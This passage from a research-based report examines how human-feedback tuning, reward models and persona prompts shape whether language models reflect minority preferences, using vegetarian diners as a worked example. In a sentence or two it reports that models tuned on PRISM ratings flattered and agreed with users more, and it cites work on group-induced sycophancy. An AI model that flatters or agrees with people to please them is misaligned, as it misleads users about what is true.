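Luo and colleagues also found that reviewers stressed the authenticity of Asian and Latin American food more in areas with fewer Asian and Hispanic residents. They take this as a sign that outsiders wrote much of this language. Omnivores could likewise write much of the text about vegan dishes, since they far outnumber vegans. But the study did not cover plant-based food or ask the model which dishes people like. A model could call every Mexican restaurant authentic and still predict each one's star rating correctly. Thomas and colleagues cite the study to support their claim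 that models favour meat, but it is evidence only that what models write about a cuisine resembles what reviewers wrote.

### Who rates the answers

Developers publish little about the people who supply human feedback. The best-known description concerns InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model tuned on human ratings. Santurkar and colleagues summarise its raters as mostly young, college-educated, and Southeast Asian or White, with almost none aged 65 or over. This fits the leanings of OpenAI's tuned models. The models may have absorbed their raters' opinions, but the match alone does not show this.

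Santurkar and colleagues could not confirm this, because OpenAI has not published who rated answers for the commercial models they tested, or what data it used. The link is also doubtful because the base models, whose answers nobody had rated, matched people over 65 poorly too, and AI21's tuned model kept much the same leanings as the base models. To establish a link, researchers would have to tune copies of one model on ratings from different groups and keep everything else the same.

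The summary of InstructGPT's raters covers age, ethnicity and education but not diet. If a team of 40 raters had the same share of vegetarians as the American public, about 5%, it would have two on average and a 13% chance of having none. Those two would have few chances to influence what the model learns about food. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 comparisons involve a choice between a meat dish and a vegetarian one, and the rest concern subjects such as tax forms or cover letters, where a rater's diet makes no difference. Vegetarians would judge about 50 of the 1,000 food comparisons.

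Raters' tastes may therefore affect a model's answers about food, but there is no direct evidence that they do. Any effect would also depend on how developers handle disagreement between raters, which is common. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, cite disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from two projects with trained raters.

### One score for two groups

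Suppose a developer asks raters whether bean chilli or beef chilli is the better dinner suggestion. Omnivores choose the beans 40% of the time and vegetarians 99% of the time. If 5% of the raters are vegetarians, the raters choose the beans in 0.95 × 40% + 0.05 × 99%, or about 43%, of comparisons. Omnivores make nearly nine in ten of those choices.

Developers usually turn such comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a reward, and that the chance of someone choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

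chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an option whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance. The developer works backwards from people's choices to find the rewards. If 43% choose the beans and 57% choose the beef, the beans' reward minus the beef's is the natural logarithm of 0.43/0.57, or about −0.28.

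The difference would have been −0.41 if the developer had used only the omnivores' choices, and +4.60 with only the vegetarians'. The pooled reward has a single difference for both groups, so it gives everyone the same 43% chance of choosing the beans, which is wrong by 3 percentage points for omnivores and 56 for vegetarians. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) cites a formal proof from 2024 that a single reward model cannot serve diverse groups of raters equitably.

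A reward model may learn the majority's tastes better because it has no information about a user's diet when the request leaves it out. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgments but is missing from the data. The model scores an answer together with the request, so if the request mentions that the user is vegetarian, it can learn to score an answer that suggests beans much higher.

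Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested how a single score serves two purposes, using a public dataset in which raters had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then tested all three on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness 4%, and the combined one 25%. The hidden context here was the raters' instructions, not their identity, and the two halves were equal in size. With a 95 to 5 split, the combined model's result would probably be much closer to that of the model trained on the larger part.

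### How tuning can magnify a majority

If developers trained a language model only to earn higher rewards, it would eventually give the highest-scoring answer every time. Xiao and colleagues point out that a 51% to 49% split among raters would then become 100% to 0% in the model's answers.

To prevent this, developers add a penalty that holds the tuned model near its starting point. Training then maximises

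average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

where β is the penalty weight. The divergence, known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one. If training succeeds completely, the result for two answers is

new odds = starting odds × e^(reward difference / β)

Suppose the starting model suggests the two chillis equally often. With a penalty weight of 1, the odds of the tuned model suggesting beans are e^−0.28, or about 0.75 to 1, so it suggests them 43% of the time, matching the raters. With a weight of 0.1, the reward difference counts ten times as much, so the odds fall to about 0.058 to 1 and the model suggests beans only 5.5% of the time. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a model virtually ignores minority preferences. In this example, those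 would include the preferences of the many omnivores who chose beans.

The tuned model's suggestions also depend on what it suggested before tuning. If its training text had more about beef and it began by suggesting beans 20% of the time, it would end at 16% with a weight of 1 and at 1.4% with a weight of 0.1. Any shortage of training text about vegetarian food would therefore carry over into the tuned model, even if the reward model matched the raters' preferences perfectly.

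A low penalty weight is not always a mistake, because real reward models are often inaccurate and a weight other than 1 may partly correct them, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. Some developers also lose information before this stage. Many prominent projects take a majority vote among raters and treat the result as the label, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026). With three raters per comparison, the beans' share of wins would fall from 43% to 39%, and with hundreds it would be close to zero.

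Xiao and colleagues looked for collapse in two small models, Llama 2 7B and OPT 1.3B. They generated two random answers to each prompt and found that the starting model often gave one of them nearly all of the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that differences in length largely explain the starting model's imbalance. A model computes an answer's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its fragments, so longer answers are usually far less probable. If each fragment had a probability of 50%, an answer with ten extra fragments would be about a thousand times less probable. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty can preserve a strong imbalance, but not that the less probable answers expressed minority opinions.

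They also tried a different penalty, which rewards variety in the model's answers. In its simplest form, it sometimes led to nonsense, including a reply that repeated the word "thank" over and over. A version that applied it only to answers with a reasonably high probability under the starting model narrowed the gap between each model's preferences and the reward model's, by 29% for one and 41% for the other. But even a perfect version would suggest beans to everyone, including vegetarians, 43% of the time.

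Preference collapse fits some of the survey results well. An OpenAI model put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, much as the formula predicts for a low penalty weight, although other features of its training could have had the same effect. Preference collapse fits the food results less well. A model that always suggests beef exaggerates beef's popularity but still picks the more popular dish, so collapse onto the majority's choice should raise pairwise accuracy. GPT-4o, however, was guessing on pairs with a vegetarian dish. The researchers also asked the models to predict what people would prefer, while the raters had mostly judged whether answers were good.

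### Pooled comparisons as an election

With more than two possible answers, the reward model has to rank them all. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it does so by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, people prefer it to each alternative. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs chosen evenly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real reward models only approximate this, because they learn from limited data and have to estimate the scores of answers that nobody compared.

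The rule is easiest to see with a third dish. Suppose 100 raters rank beef chilli, bean chilli and cheese pizza:

- 51 omnivores prefer beef to pizza and pizza to beans.
- 44 omnivores prefer pizza to beef and beef to beans.
- 5 vegetarians prefer pizza to beans and beans to beef.

Beef gets 51% against pizza and 95% against beans, an average of 73%. Pizza gets 49% against beef and 100% against beans, an average of 74.5%, so pizza wins. A Borda count can therefore help a minority whose members like something that most other people also find acceptable. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support, and note the usual criticism that it rewards bland answers.

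Pizza wins only because the beans were an option. If the developer had left them out, beef would have won 51 to 49. So a reward model's ranking can depend on which answers are in the comparison set, and a language model usually generates those answers. A language model that rarely suggests vegetarian dishes would therefore affect the ranking before people compared any answers.

The rule also gives little weight to how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This spares the majority a minor annoyance but deprives the minority of information they badly need.

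The chilli example works the same way if vegetarians make up 10% of the raters. If each group's reward difference measures how strongly it feels, the average is 0.9 × −0.41 + 0.1 × 4.60, or about +0.09, in favour of beans. The pooled comparisons give −0.16, in favour of beef. However, people who always choose beans may not feel strongly about them, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone cannot always reveal the average strength of preference. They also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

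Not everyone accepts that the Borda count describes normal practice. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a later result that training can follow the majority's choice in every pair if a single rater judges each comparison. Beef would then beat pizza, but the choice between the two chillis would stay the same, since beef wins under either rule.

### Adding a few more vegetarians

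The table shows how recruiting more vegetarian raters would affect the choice between the two chillis, again assuming that the model starts by suggesting them equally often.

| Vegetarians among the raters | Comparisons won by beans | Reward difference | Model suggests beans, weight 1 | Model suggests beans, weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | −0.41 | 40% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 43% | −0.28 | 43% | 5.5% |
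| 10% | 46% | −0.16 | 46% | 16% |
| 20% | 52% | +0.07 | 52% | 67% |

Each additional percentage point of vegetarians among the raters raises the beans' share of wins by about 0.6 points. If vegetarians doubled from 5% to 10% of raters, beef would still win more often. The beans would win as often as beef only if vegetarians made up 17% of raters, more than three times their share of the population. With a low penalty weight, the model's suggestions change faster than the score does, but when 10% of raters are vegetarian, it would still suggest beef to vegetarians 84% of the time.

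Recruiting even more vegetarians creates the opposite problem. With 20% vegetarians and a weight of 0.1, the model suggests beans to everyone 67% of the time, although omnivores chose them only 40% of the time. It still suggests beef to vegetarians a third of the time. No mix of raters can make a single score right for both groups, so several researchers want to record preferences by person or group instead of pooling them anonymously. But *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) points out that this leaves open how to combine the preferences afterwards. If a chatbot has to suggest one dinner without knowing who will eat it, someone still has to decide how much the vegetarians' preference should count.

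## Whether feedback from more kinds of people improves the models

Developers can record who gave each answer, collect more answers from small groups, and train a model to account for the differences, rather than pooling everyone's ratings into one anonymous score. Supporters of this approach think the gap between groups comes mainly from a lack of the right data, which developers could fix. The evidence for survey questions is good. Models trained on particular groups' answers became much better at predicting those groups' answers, and also at predicting answers for some groups and questions left out of the training. There is weaker evidence that more diverse raters improve a chatbot, and nobody appears to have tested either idea on food.

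### PRISM

The best-known collection of diverse feedback is PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through the online platform Prolific. The British and American samples, about 300 people each, roughly matched the census by age, gender and ethnicity, and 33 smaller studies covered other countries. Each participant filled in a profile and held about six conversations with chatbots, some on any subject they liked and others about personal values or controversial issues. Up to four of 21 language models answered the first message in each conversation, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, each linked to a participant's profile. All the participants spoke English, and they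 were still disproportionately White, Western and educated.

To test whether it matters whom a developer asks for feedback, Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew small panels from the American participants. Each panel picked the model it rated highest, and the researchers measured how well that model suited everyone else. Panels of 100 men chose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by mixed panels of the same size. Panels of 100 White people chose slightly better than mixed panels for the population on average, but their choices left non-White participants worse off. Even the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when they compared it with up to three others.

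These panels were choosing between finished models, so the result does not show that training on diverse ratings improves a model. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested that in *PRISM-X*, for which 530 of the original participants returned in 2025. The researchers tuned one copy of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the pooled PRISM ratings, and another that also learned a short numerical code for each person. Participants then talked to both tuned models without knowing which was which. They also talked to the original model and to a version whose prompt described them.

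| | First choice after one reply | Rating out of 100, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned, with a personal code | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original model | 22.0% | – |
| Participant described in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the pooled ratings, and the personal code added only about 1.5 points. But the experiment did not include a model tuned on the same number of ratings from a narrow group of people, so the improvement may have had little to do with diversity. The tuned models also wrote longer first replies (an average of 355 characters, against 306), and every extra 100 characters raised a reply's odds of being chosen by 57%. After the researchers controlled for length, much of the pooled model's advantage disappeared, though the personal version kept a significant lead. Both tuned models also flattered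 people and agreed with them more.

The participants were judging models that had learned from their own earlier ratings. In *PEBS* (2026), a reward model trained on ratings from 1,113 PRISM participants picked the preferred answer in 64% of comparisons by 278 others, whose ratings were not used in training. That is clearly better than guessing, but it leaves a lot of disagreement unexplained.

### When all the answers are alike

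*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) argues that recruiting different raters does not help much if they all have to choose between similar answers. The researchers, most of them at Meta, had YouGov survey 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between chatbot answers that the researchers had selected to reflect different values. For example, a chatbot might offer a grieving user religious comfort or tell them that healing takes time.

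People's choices varied widely within every country. The 21 language models in the study varied much less, and their English answers nearly always leaned towards secular values and self-expression. When a model wrote four separate answers to the same request, on average only 15% of the sets contained one that reflected traditional values, so a rater who wanted such an answer usually had none to choose.

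Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write all four answers together and make them represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%.

The researchers then checked whether the variety helped training. They had GPT-4o act as a rater who held a particular value and choose the answers to PRISM's prompts that best fitted it. Models tuned on ordinary sets of answers hardly moved towards the value, and when GPT-4o compared them with the original model, it chose them only about half the time. This was true even of the original PRISM answers, which came from 21 different models. Models tuned on the varied sets won around 70% to 90% of the time. Since GPT-4o both chose the training examples and judged the results, these figures measure what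 a method can learn from the answers, not whether real people were any happier with the models.

The dataset that followed, Community Alignment, has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. A data-labelling company recruited the raters, who earned $28 to $90 an hour. The typical rater made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can see how much they disagree. The raters are still not a cross-section of the world. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out that White Americans are the dominant group in Community Alignment, as White Americans and Britons are in PRISM.

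The same problem could easily arise with food. If a chatbot suggests four beef chillis, vegetarian raters can only pick the least unappealing one, so the developer learns nothing about what they think of beans, however many of them give feedback.

### Scoring for the worst-served group

Once developers have varied feedback, they need a way to use it that does not average the minority away. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) propose one in *MaxMin-RLHF*. Instead of the average reward across all raters, training maximises

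average reward of the worst-served group − β × divergence from the starting model

where β is again the penalty weight. The method does not need to know who belongs to which group. A developer decides how many groups to look for and starts with one reward model for each. The program assigns every rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each reward model on its own raters, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. It then tunes the language model in small steps, each time finding the group with the lowest average reward and adjusting the model in that group's favour.

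Chakraborty and colleagues tested this with two groups of raters with different preferences, all simulated by GPT-4. A single reward model correctly predicted 70% of one group's choices when the groups were equal in size, but only 42%, worse than guessing, when the other group was ten times larger. For three pairs of groups, the researchers then tuned the small model Tulu 2 7B in several ways and had GPT-4 judge how often its answers beat the original model's according to the smaller group's preferences.

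| | MaxMin | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Second pair | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Third pair | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

The minority gained 10 to 15 points over the lopsided single reward, and the majority lost nothing. However, the MaxMin reward models appear to have learned from equal numbers of raters from each group, so the middle column is a fairer comparison, and the gain over it is 2 to 8 points. With only 50 test prompts, a difference of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance.

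The simulated raters are another reason for caution, because they probably agree with their own group more consistently than people do. In the PRISM-X experiment, GPT-4o simulated each participant. It ranked the four chatbots in nearly the same overall order as people did, but it identified an individual's favourite only 40% of the time, even after reading that person's conversations. By comparison, people's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. The MaxMin method sorted new raters into the right groups, but those raters came from the same two groups as the training raters. The method doesn't protect a group with no raters, because that group gets no reward model.

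The objective itself also poses a difficulty, because people's choices show how much more they like one dish than another, but not whether vegetarians are better served overall than omnivores. In the earlier chilli example, the reward for beans minus the reward for beef was −0.41 for omnivores and +4.60 for vegetarians. Suppose the penalty is too small to matter. If beef counts as zero for both groups, only omnivores can lose from a suggestion of beans, so the rule always suggests beef. If each group's favourite counts as zero, the rule suggests beans 92% of the time. If zero is halfway between the two dishes, it suggests each half the time. The raters' choices are the same in all three cases, so somebody has to decide what it means for two groups to be equally well served, and the size of the groups plays no part in that decision.

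### A separate reward for each group or person

If a developer knows who is asking, it can avoid this problem by giving different groups different answers. According to Halpern and colleagues, the usual method is to group raters by their demographic traits or by patterns in their choices, then train a reward model for each group. The reward model for omnivores could then score beef chilli above beans, and the one for vegetarians could do the reverse.

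Few people rate enough answers to support a reward model of their own. Methods for individuals therefore assume that everyone's taste is a mixture of a few common patterns:

a person's reward for an answer = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + …

Here r₁ and r₂ are scores that the model learns from everybody, perhaps one for meatiness and one for spiciness, and the weights w₁ and w₂ belong to the individual. The program can then estimate a new user's weights from only a few choices, though even this can be hard with existing data. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which adapts reward models to new people from a few examples, had an average of six conversations per PRISM participant. The PRISM-X codes were also mixtures of this sort, but PRISM-X gives anyone who was not in the training data a generic code, so it would treat a new vegetarian user like everyone else.

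Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested tuning for groups more systematically in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*. They turned Pew's survey questions into chatbot conversations and tuned four small models separately for each of 13 groups, defined by party, gender, education, income or marital status. Models tuned for groups in the same category, such as Democrats and Republicans, got the same amount of training. On new questions where the groups disagreed, the untuned models gave the group's most common answer 29% of the time. The best tuning method raised this to 41%, while naming the group in the prompt raised it only to 30%.

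Accuracy improved for every group, but the gap between the most and least accurately predicted groups grew in every category, though for education and income the increase could be chance. Democrats started ahead of Republicans and gained more, so their gap roughly doubled. Women started behind men, gained about three times as much and overtook them. Equal amounts of data did not produce equal accuracy, but Zhao and colleagues point out that unequal gains are not necessarily unfair, since some groups may be harder to predict. Their results do not suggest that the smaller or poorer group always fares worst.

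Tuning a model for one group can also make its predictions for other groups less accurate. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports that models trained towards one group's majority positions became worse at answering as anyone else when asked to. Further training in recognising both sides' positions partly restored this ability. The models could then take the requested side on 66% of political questions and 78% of religious ones, although their default answers still followed the original training about 90% of the time. A firm that tunes a model on vegetarians' answers would benefit from keeping an untuned copy to predict other people's answers.

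### Training directly on survey answers

The strongest evidence comes from a method that does not use ratings of chatbot answers at all. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models to predict how a named group had answered a survey question. Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,362 questions, nearly all from Pew polls, and about 70,000 sets of answers by 22 groups. For each question and group, training reduces

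the sum over all options of p × log(p / q)

where p is the share of the group that chose the option and q is the share the model predicts. This penalises a model severely for ruling out answers that people actually give. For a group that splits 50/30/15/5, random answers have a penalty of 0.24. A model that predicts 98/1/0.5/0.5 has a penalty of 1.31, even though it has the right favourite.

The researchers tested four models on the OpinionQA questions, whose polls they had kept out of training, and on the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table gives the average distance between the models' answers and people's answers, so lower is better. The last column shows the error that remains when a second sample of people replaces the model.

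| | Random answers | Best prompt for each model | After training | Second sample of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 0.178 | 0.138 to 0.173 | 0.094 to 0.106 | 0.031 |
| General Social Survey | 0.208 | 0.160 to 0.206 | 0.096 to 0.121 | 0.033 |

Training reduced the error by about a third to two-fifths, though the paper's abstract says up to 46%. Before training, the weakest model was barely better than random answers, which fits the objection to the 2023 survey results. *Prompts to Proxies* (2025), a comparison by other researchers, found an error of 0.107 for the released SubPOP model on OpinionQA, but warned that the model might need retraining for a different survey.

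Training improved predictions for all 22 groups. For Llama 2 7B, it closed 38% to 54% of the gap between the prompted model and the second sample of people. The gain for people without a high school diploma, whose survey results were among the noisiest, was near the top of that range. Suh and colleagues think the gains were similar because every group had the same number of training examples, but equal training did not produce equal gains in the later experiment with 13 groups.

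The model also improved for groups it had not been trained on. None of the training examples described people by age, but training closed 38% to 55% of the gap for the four age groups. It closed 44% for people over 65, whom the 2023 models had matched poorly, though the model's remaining error was largest for this group. This is encouraging for predicting groups with little data. But people over 65 had answered the training surveys as members of other groups, such as Southerners or Republicans, and the new questions resembled the old ones. To predict vegetarians' opinions of a bean burger, the model would have to generalize much further from its training data.

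More data would probably improve the models, but slowly. Training on a quarter of SubPOP produced about three-quarters of the improvement, and the researchers estimate that one of their models would need 25 times the data in SubPOP to reach an error of 0.07. Larger collections already exist. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes training on 2.9 million answers from 210 social science experiments.

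Training can also correct models' tendency to give everyone in a group the same answer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that training on about 3,000 individual survey answers was enough to bring the typical variety of four models' answers to within 10% of people's in three surveys. One model got worse when trained on too few examples.

The training data must contain the differences a developer wants the model to learn. da Silva and colleagues tuned models on Germany's or Mexico's national survey results. Training on Mexican results moved the models' average closer to the average of the Mexican groups, but it did not improve the pattern of differences between those groups. This is unsurprising, because national totals do not show which groups disagree. Likewise, a survey of what Americans like to eat would not teach a model what American vegetarians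 like unless it reported their answers separately.

Text written by a group's members seems to be a weaker substitute. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested a model tuned on posts from Reddit forums for groups such as Germans, women and conservatives. It matched each group's answers to single questions better than a model with a persona prompt. But neither model came close to reproducing how answers to different questions correlate, such as whether groups that value family more also value authority more. This would matter to a food company that sells a range of products, because it would need to know whether people who like its bean burger also like its tofu.

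### Whether the survey alone would do

In *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2025) object that if a firm has to survey people to train the model, it might as well use the survey results. They took small samples from large surveys and tried to predict the full results. Using the sample's own figures gave an average error of 0.135. Training in the style of SubPOP gave 0.119 to 0.139, depending on the model, so it did not always improve on the sample.

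Huang and colleagues' method reduced the error to between 0.103 and 0.113. It trains the model on the sample, then compares answers from groups that differ in only one trait. If city dwellers like a product more than country people do in most age groups, the method assumes a similar difference among the over-65s, even if the sample contains only a dozen of them from the country. It corrects the smaller group in each pair, where the survey figures are least reliable. They estimate that a firm could reach the same accuracy with 53% to 69% fewer respondents.

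The method also worked without any answers from the target survey. With the model Qwen3-32B, it reduced the error by 42% on new questions, 41% for new populations and 32% when both were new, compared with asking the untrained model. A survey of 1,000 Americans would include about 50 vegetarians, too few to divide reliably by age and sex, so this method might be the most useful one for a food company. It would give wrong estimates, though, if the differences between vegetarians and omnivores depended on age.

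A firm with enough data may not need a language model either. Suh, Moon and Chang (2025), in *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation*, built a program that learns only from who chose what, much as a film website recommends films. It predicted people's missing answers at least as well as tuned language models with about a thousand times as many parameters. It needed a language model's help only for questions that nobody had answered yet. For a food company, those would be questions about new recipes, which are the main reason to want predictions.

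### Objections to representing every group

Some critics doubt that a model should match every group's opinions, because it might repeat prejudices or tell people what they want to hear. Kirk and colleagues warn that people's preferences can conflict with their own interests or with other people's, and give the example of users who want chatbots to seem human despite evidence of harm. This is a serious objection to tuning the opinions a chatbot expresses, but a weak one to using a model for prediction. A company can use a model to predict how vegetarians would rate a burger without wanting it to express vegetarian views.

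The two are not completely separate, because tuning can have side effects. In the experiment with 13 groups, models tuned on Democrats' answers mostly became more approving of people who described a personal conflict, and those tuned on Republicans' answers became less so, although the conflicts were unrelated to the survey. A company that also used its tuned model to talk to customers would need to check for such changes.

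Someone also has to choose the groups. Zhao and colleagues had no group for people who lean towards neither party or for people who are neither men nor women, and they combined divorced, separated and widowed people into one group. They also kept only each group's most common answer, which discarded the answers of even large minorities within a group. The MaxMin method avoids some of these decisions by finding groups from people's choices, but a developer still has to choose the number of groups. With two groups, it might divide food raters by whether they like spicy food.

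Recent papers mostly respond by asking developers to state their choices, which at least makes those choices easier to criticise. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that nobody can tell whether a model has succeeded unless its developer names the people it is supposed to reflect. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) treats the choice as a budget problem, in which a developer sets explicit priorities between groups and then works out whose feedback to buy.

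### No tests on food

Nobody appears to have tested PRISM, Community Alignment, MaxMin, SubPOP or their successors on how well they predict food preferences. Thomas and colleagues call for better preference prediction to support sustainable food, but they did not train a model on more diverse feedback. The closest results come from the small statistical model that improved TasteBench predictions after training on tasting records, and from the toothpaste and laptop surveys that improved predictions only for the same kind of product. Neither includes separate results for vegetarians.

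The existing datasets could not easily fill the gap, because they rarely record diet. PRISM's profile asks about religion, education and marital status, but not diet. If 5% of its participants were vegetarian, that would be about 75 people with 400 conversations in total, and recipes and cooking are only one of PRISM's 22 topics. Community Alignment probably includes more vegetarians because it recruited in India, but it balanced its samples by age, gender and ethnicity, not diet. A question about diet would take each new participant a few seconds.

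Even then, a participant might prefer one lentil recipe to another only because it is longer, as the PRISM-X participants liked longer replies. Such ratings could teach a chatbot to stop suggesting beef to vegetarians. But to teach a model which of two lentil loaves vegetarians find dry, a developer would need ratings from vegetarians who had eaten both.

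## Whether describing the person to the model is enough

Few food companies have the data to tune a model on a group's answers, but any of them can add "answer as a vegan" to a prompt. If this worked well, a company could estimate any minority's preferences at almost no cost. Such descriptions do change a model's answers, but they help most where a trait largely determines the answer and much less with opinions. The evidence on whether longer descriptions work better is mixed.

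### Short descriptions

Santurkar and colleagues tried three ways of describing a group to a model. One prompt began with a survey question, such as which party the respondent supports, and its answer. Another began with a short first-person statement of the same fact. The third told the model to answer as if it were, say, a Democrat. The researchers tested these prompts for 22 groups, using 500 questions on which the groups often disagreed.

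Nearly all the groups gained by similar, modest amounts, so the disparities between them remained. The scoring was also generous because it counted only the best of the three prompts. Picking the best of three would raise the score a little even if the descriptions changed the answers at random, and a company running a new survey cannot know which wording will work best. In the later experiment with 13 groups, naming the group raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, far less than tuning did.

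One reason may be that text about a group often comes from people outside it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, note that training text rarely records who wrote it, so a model cannot easily separate what vegans write from what others write about them. To see whether this matters, they collected answers from 3,200 people, covering 16 identities such as race, gender and disability. Some people answered as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would. For several groups, the answers of the four models tested were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers.

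The models' answers for a given group also varied less than its members' answers did, which the researchers call flattening. They attribute this to training, which rewards the most likely answer and gives models little reason to produce less common ones. Some changes to the prompt, such as using a name associated with a group instead of the group's label, reduced these problems but did not remove them. None of the 16 identities was a diet, but the argument about authorship should apply to vegans too.

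Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, found a similar lack of variety in ChatGPT. They gave it the traits of real participants in the American National Election Studies and had it rate feelings towards 11 social and political groups from 0 to 100. The average ratings were close to people's, but the spread was too narrow. The researchers then estimated how each trait affected the ratings with the others held constant. About 48% of these estimates differed significantly from those based on the real survey, and 32% of the ones that differed (about 15% of all the estimates) had the opposite sign. In food research, this kind of error could lead researchers to conclude that older people like a product more when they like it less, even though the product's average rating is right.

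ChatGPT also produced a noticeably different distribution of ratings when given the same prompt three months later. This study used a model from 2023, so its exact figures are of limited interest now.

### Predicting one person's answers

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tests whether a model given a description of a person predicts their answers better than a table of what people with the same traits usually answer. The researchers used 10 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers American attitudes, and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries. Four models predicted real respondents' answers from traits such as age, sex, education and, for Americans, political views. The researchers built the table from half of the survey participants, then tested both the table and the models on people from the other half.

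| | General Social Survey | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 24.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 17.9% |

Sonnet scored higher when asked for a percentage for each option instead of a single answer. It reached 58.9% on the American questions, tying with the table, and 27.7% on the others, still 11 points behind the table. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached 62.2% on the American questions, higher than any language model.

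Scoring only exact matches exaggerates the gap on the World Values Survey. Many of its questions have a ten-point scale, and a model that predicts 7 for someone who answered 8 gets no credit. Measured by distance, the best model missed by 1.83 points on average and the table by 1.74, a much smaller difference. The table also needs survey answers that a company with a new product would not have. Still, if a persona prompt cannot beat a table of averages, the company learns little about the individual from it.

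The models did better on the overall spread of answers. When Sonnet gave percentages, its combined answers to the American questions came close to the public's. A company that checked only the combined answers would have found the simulation convincing.

Small changes to the prompt also affected the answers. Rewriting the list of traits as a sentence changed about 9% of the Claude models' answers to the American questions, and reversing the order of the answer options changed about 10%. Repeating an identical prompt changed only 1% to 3%.

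### Whether models exaggerate differences between groups or shrink them

Chen and colleagues conclude that models treat a person's traits as far more decisive than they are. Their measure is the share of variation in answers that group membership explains:

variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)

Political views explained about 10% of the variation in Americans' real answers about gender roles but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% for Americans and up to 67% for the models.

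The paper presents this as the opposite of flattening, but the measure also rises when a model makes the members of each group too similar. Suppose omnivores and vegetarians, in equal numbers, rate a bean burger 4.0 and 4.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 within each group. Diet then explains under 2% of the variation. If a model gets both averages right but gives everyone in a group nearly the same rating, with a standard deviation of 0.2, diet explains 50%. Flattening within groups can therefore account for much of the apparent exaggeration of group differences.

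Chen and colleagues also compared the gap between the highest and lowest groups on each question. With Sonnet's single answers, the typical gap was 2.3 times the real one in the American survey and 2.5 times in the international one. The wrong group also came out as the most extreme in 50% and 72% of comparisons, respectively. Flattening within groups can't fully explain these errors, but small samples may account for some of them. The human figures come from thousands of people, but the model's come from only about 100 simulated respondents per question. Dividing so few respondents into many groups widens the gap between the highest and lowest by chance. With 100 people in seven groups, even random answers would make the groups appear to explain about 6% of the variation. The typical excess in the American survey, 3 to 10 percentage points, is therefore weak evidence, though the figures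 for banks and gender roles are much too large to be due to chance.

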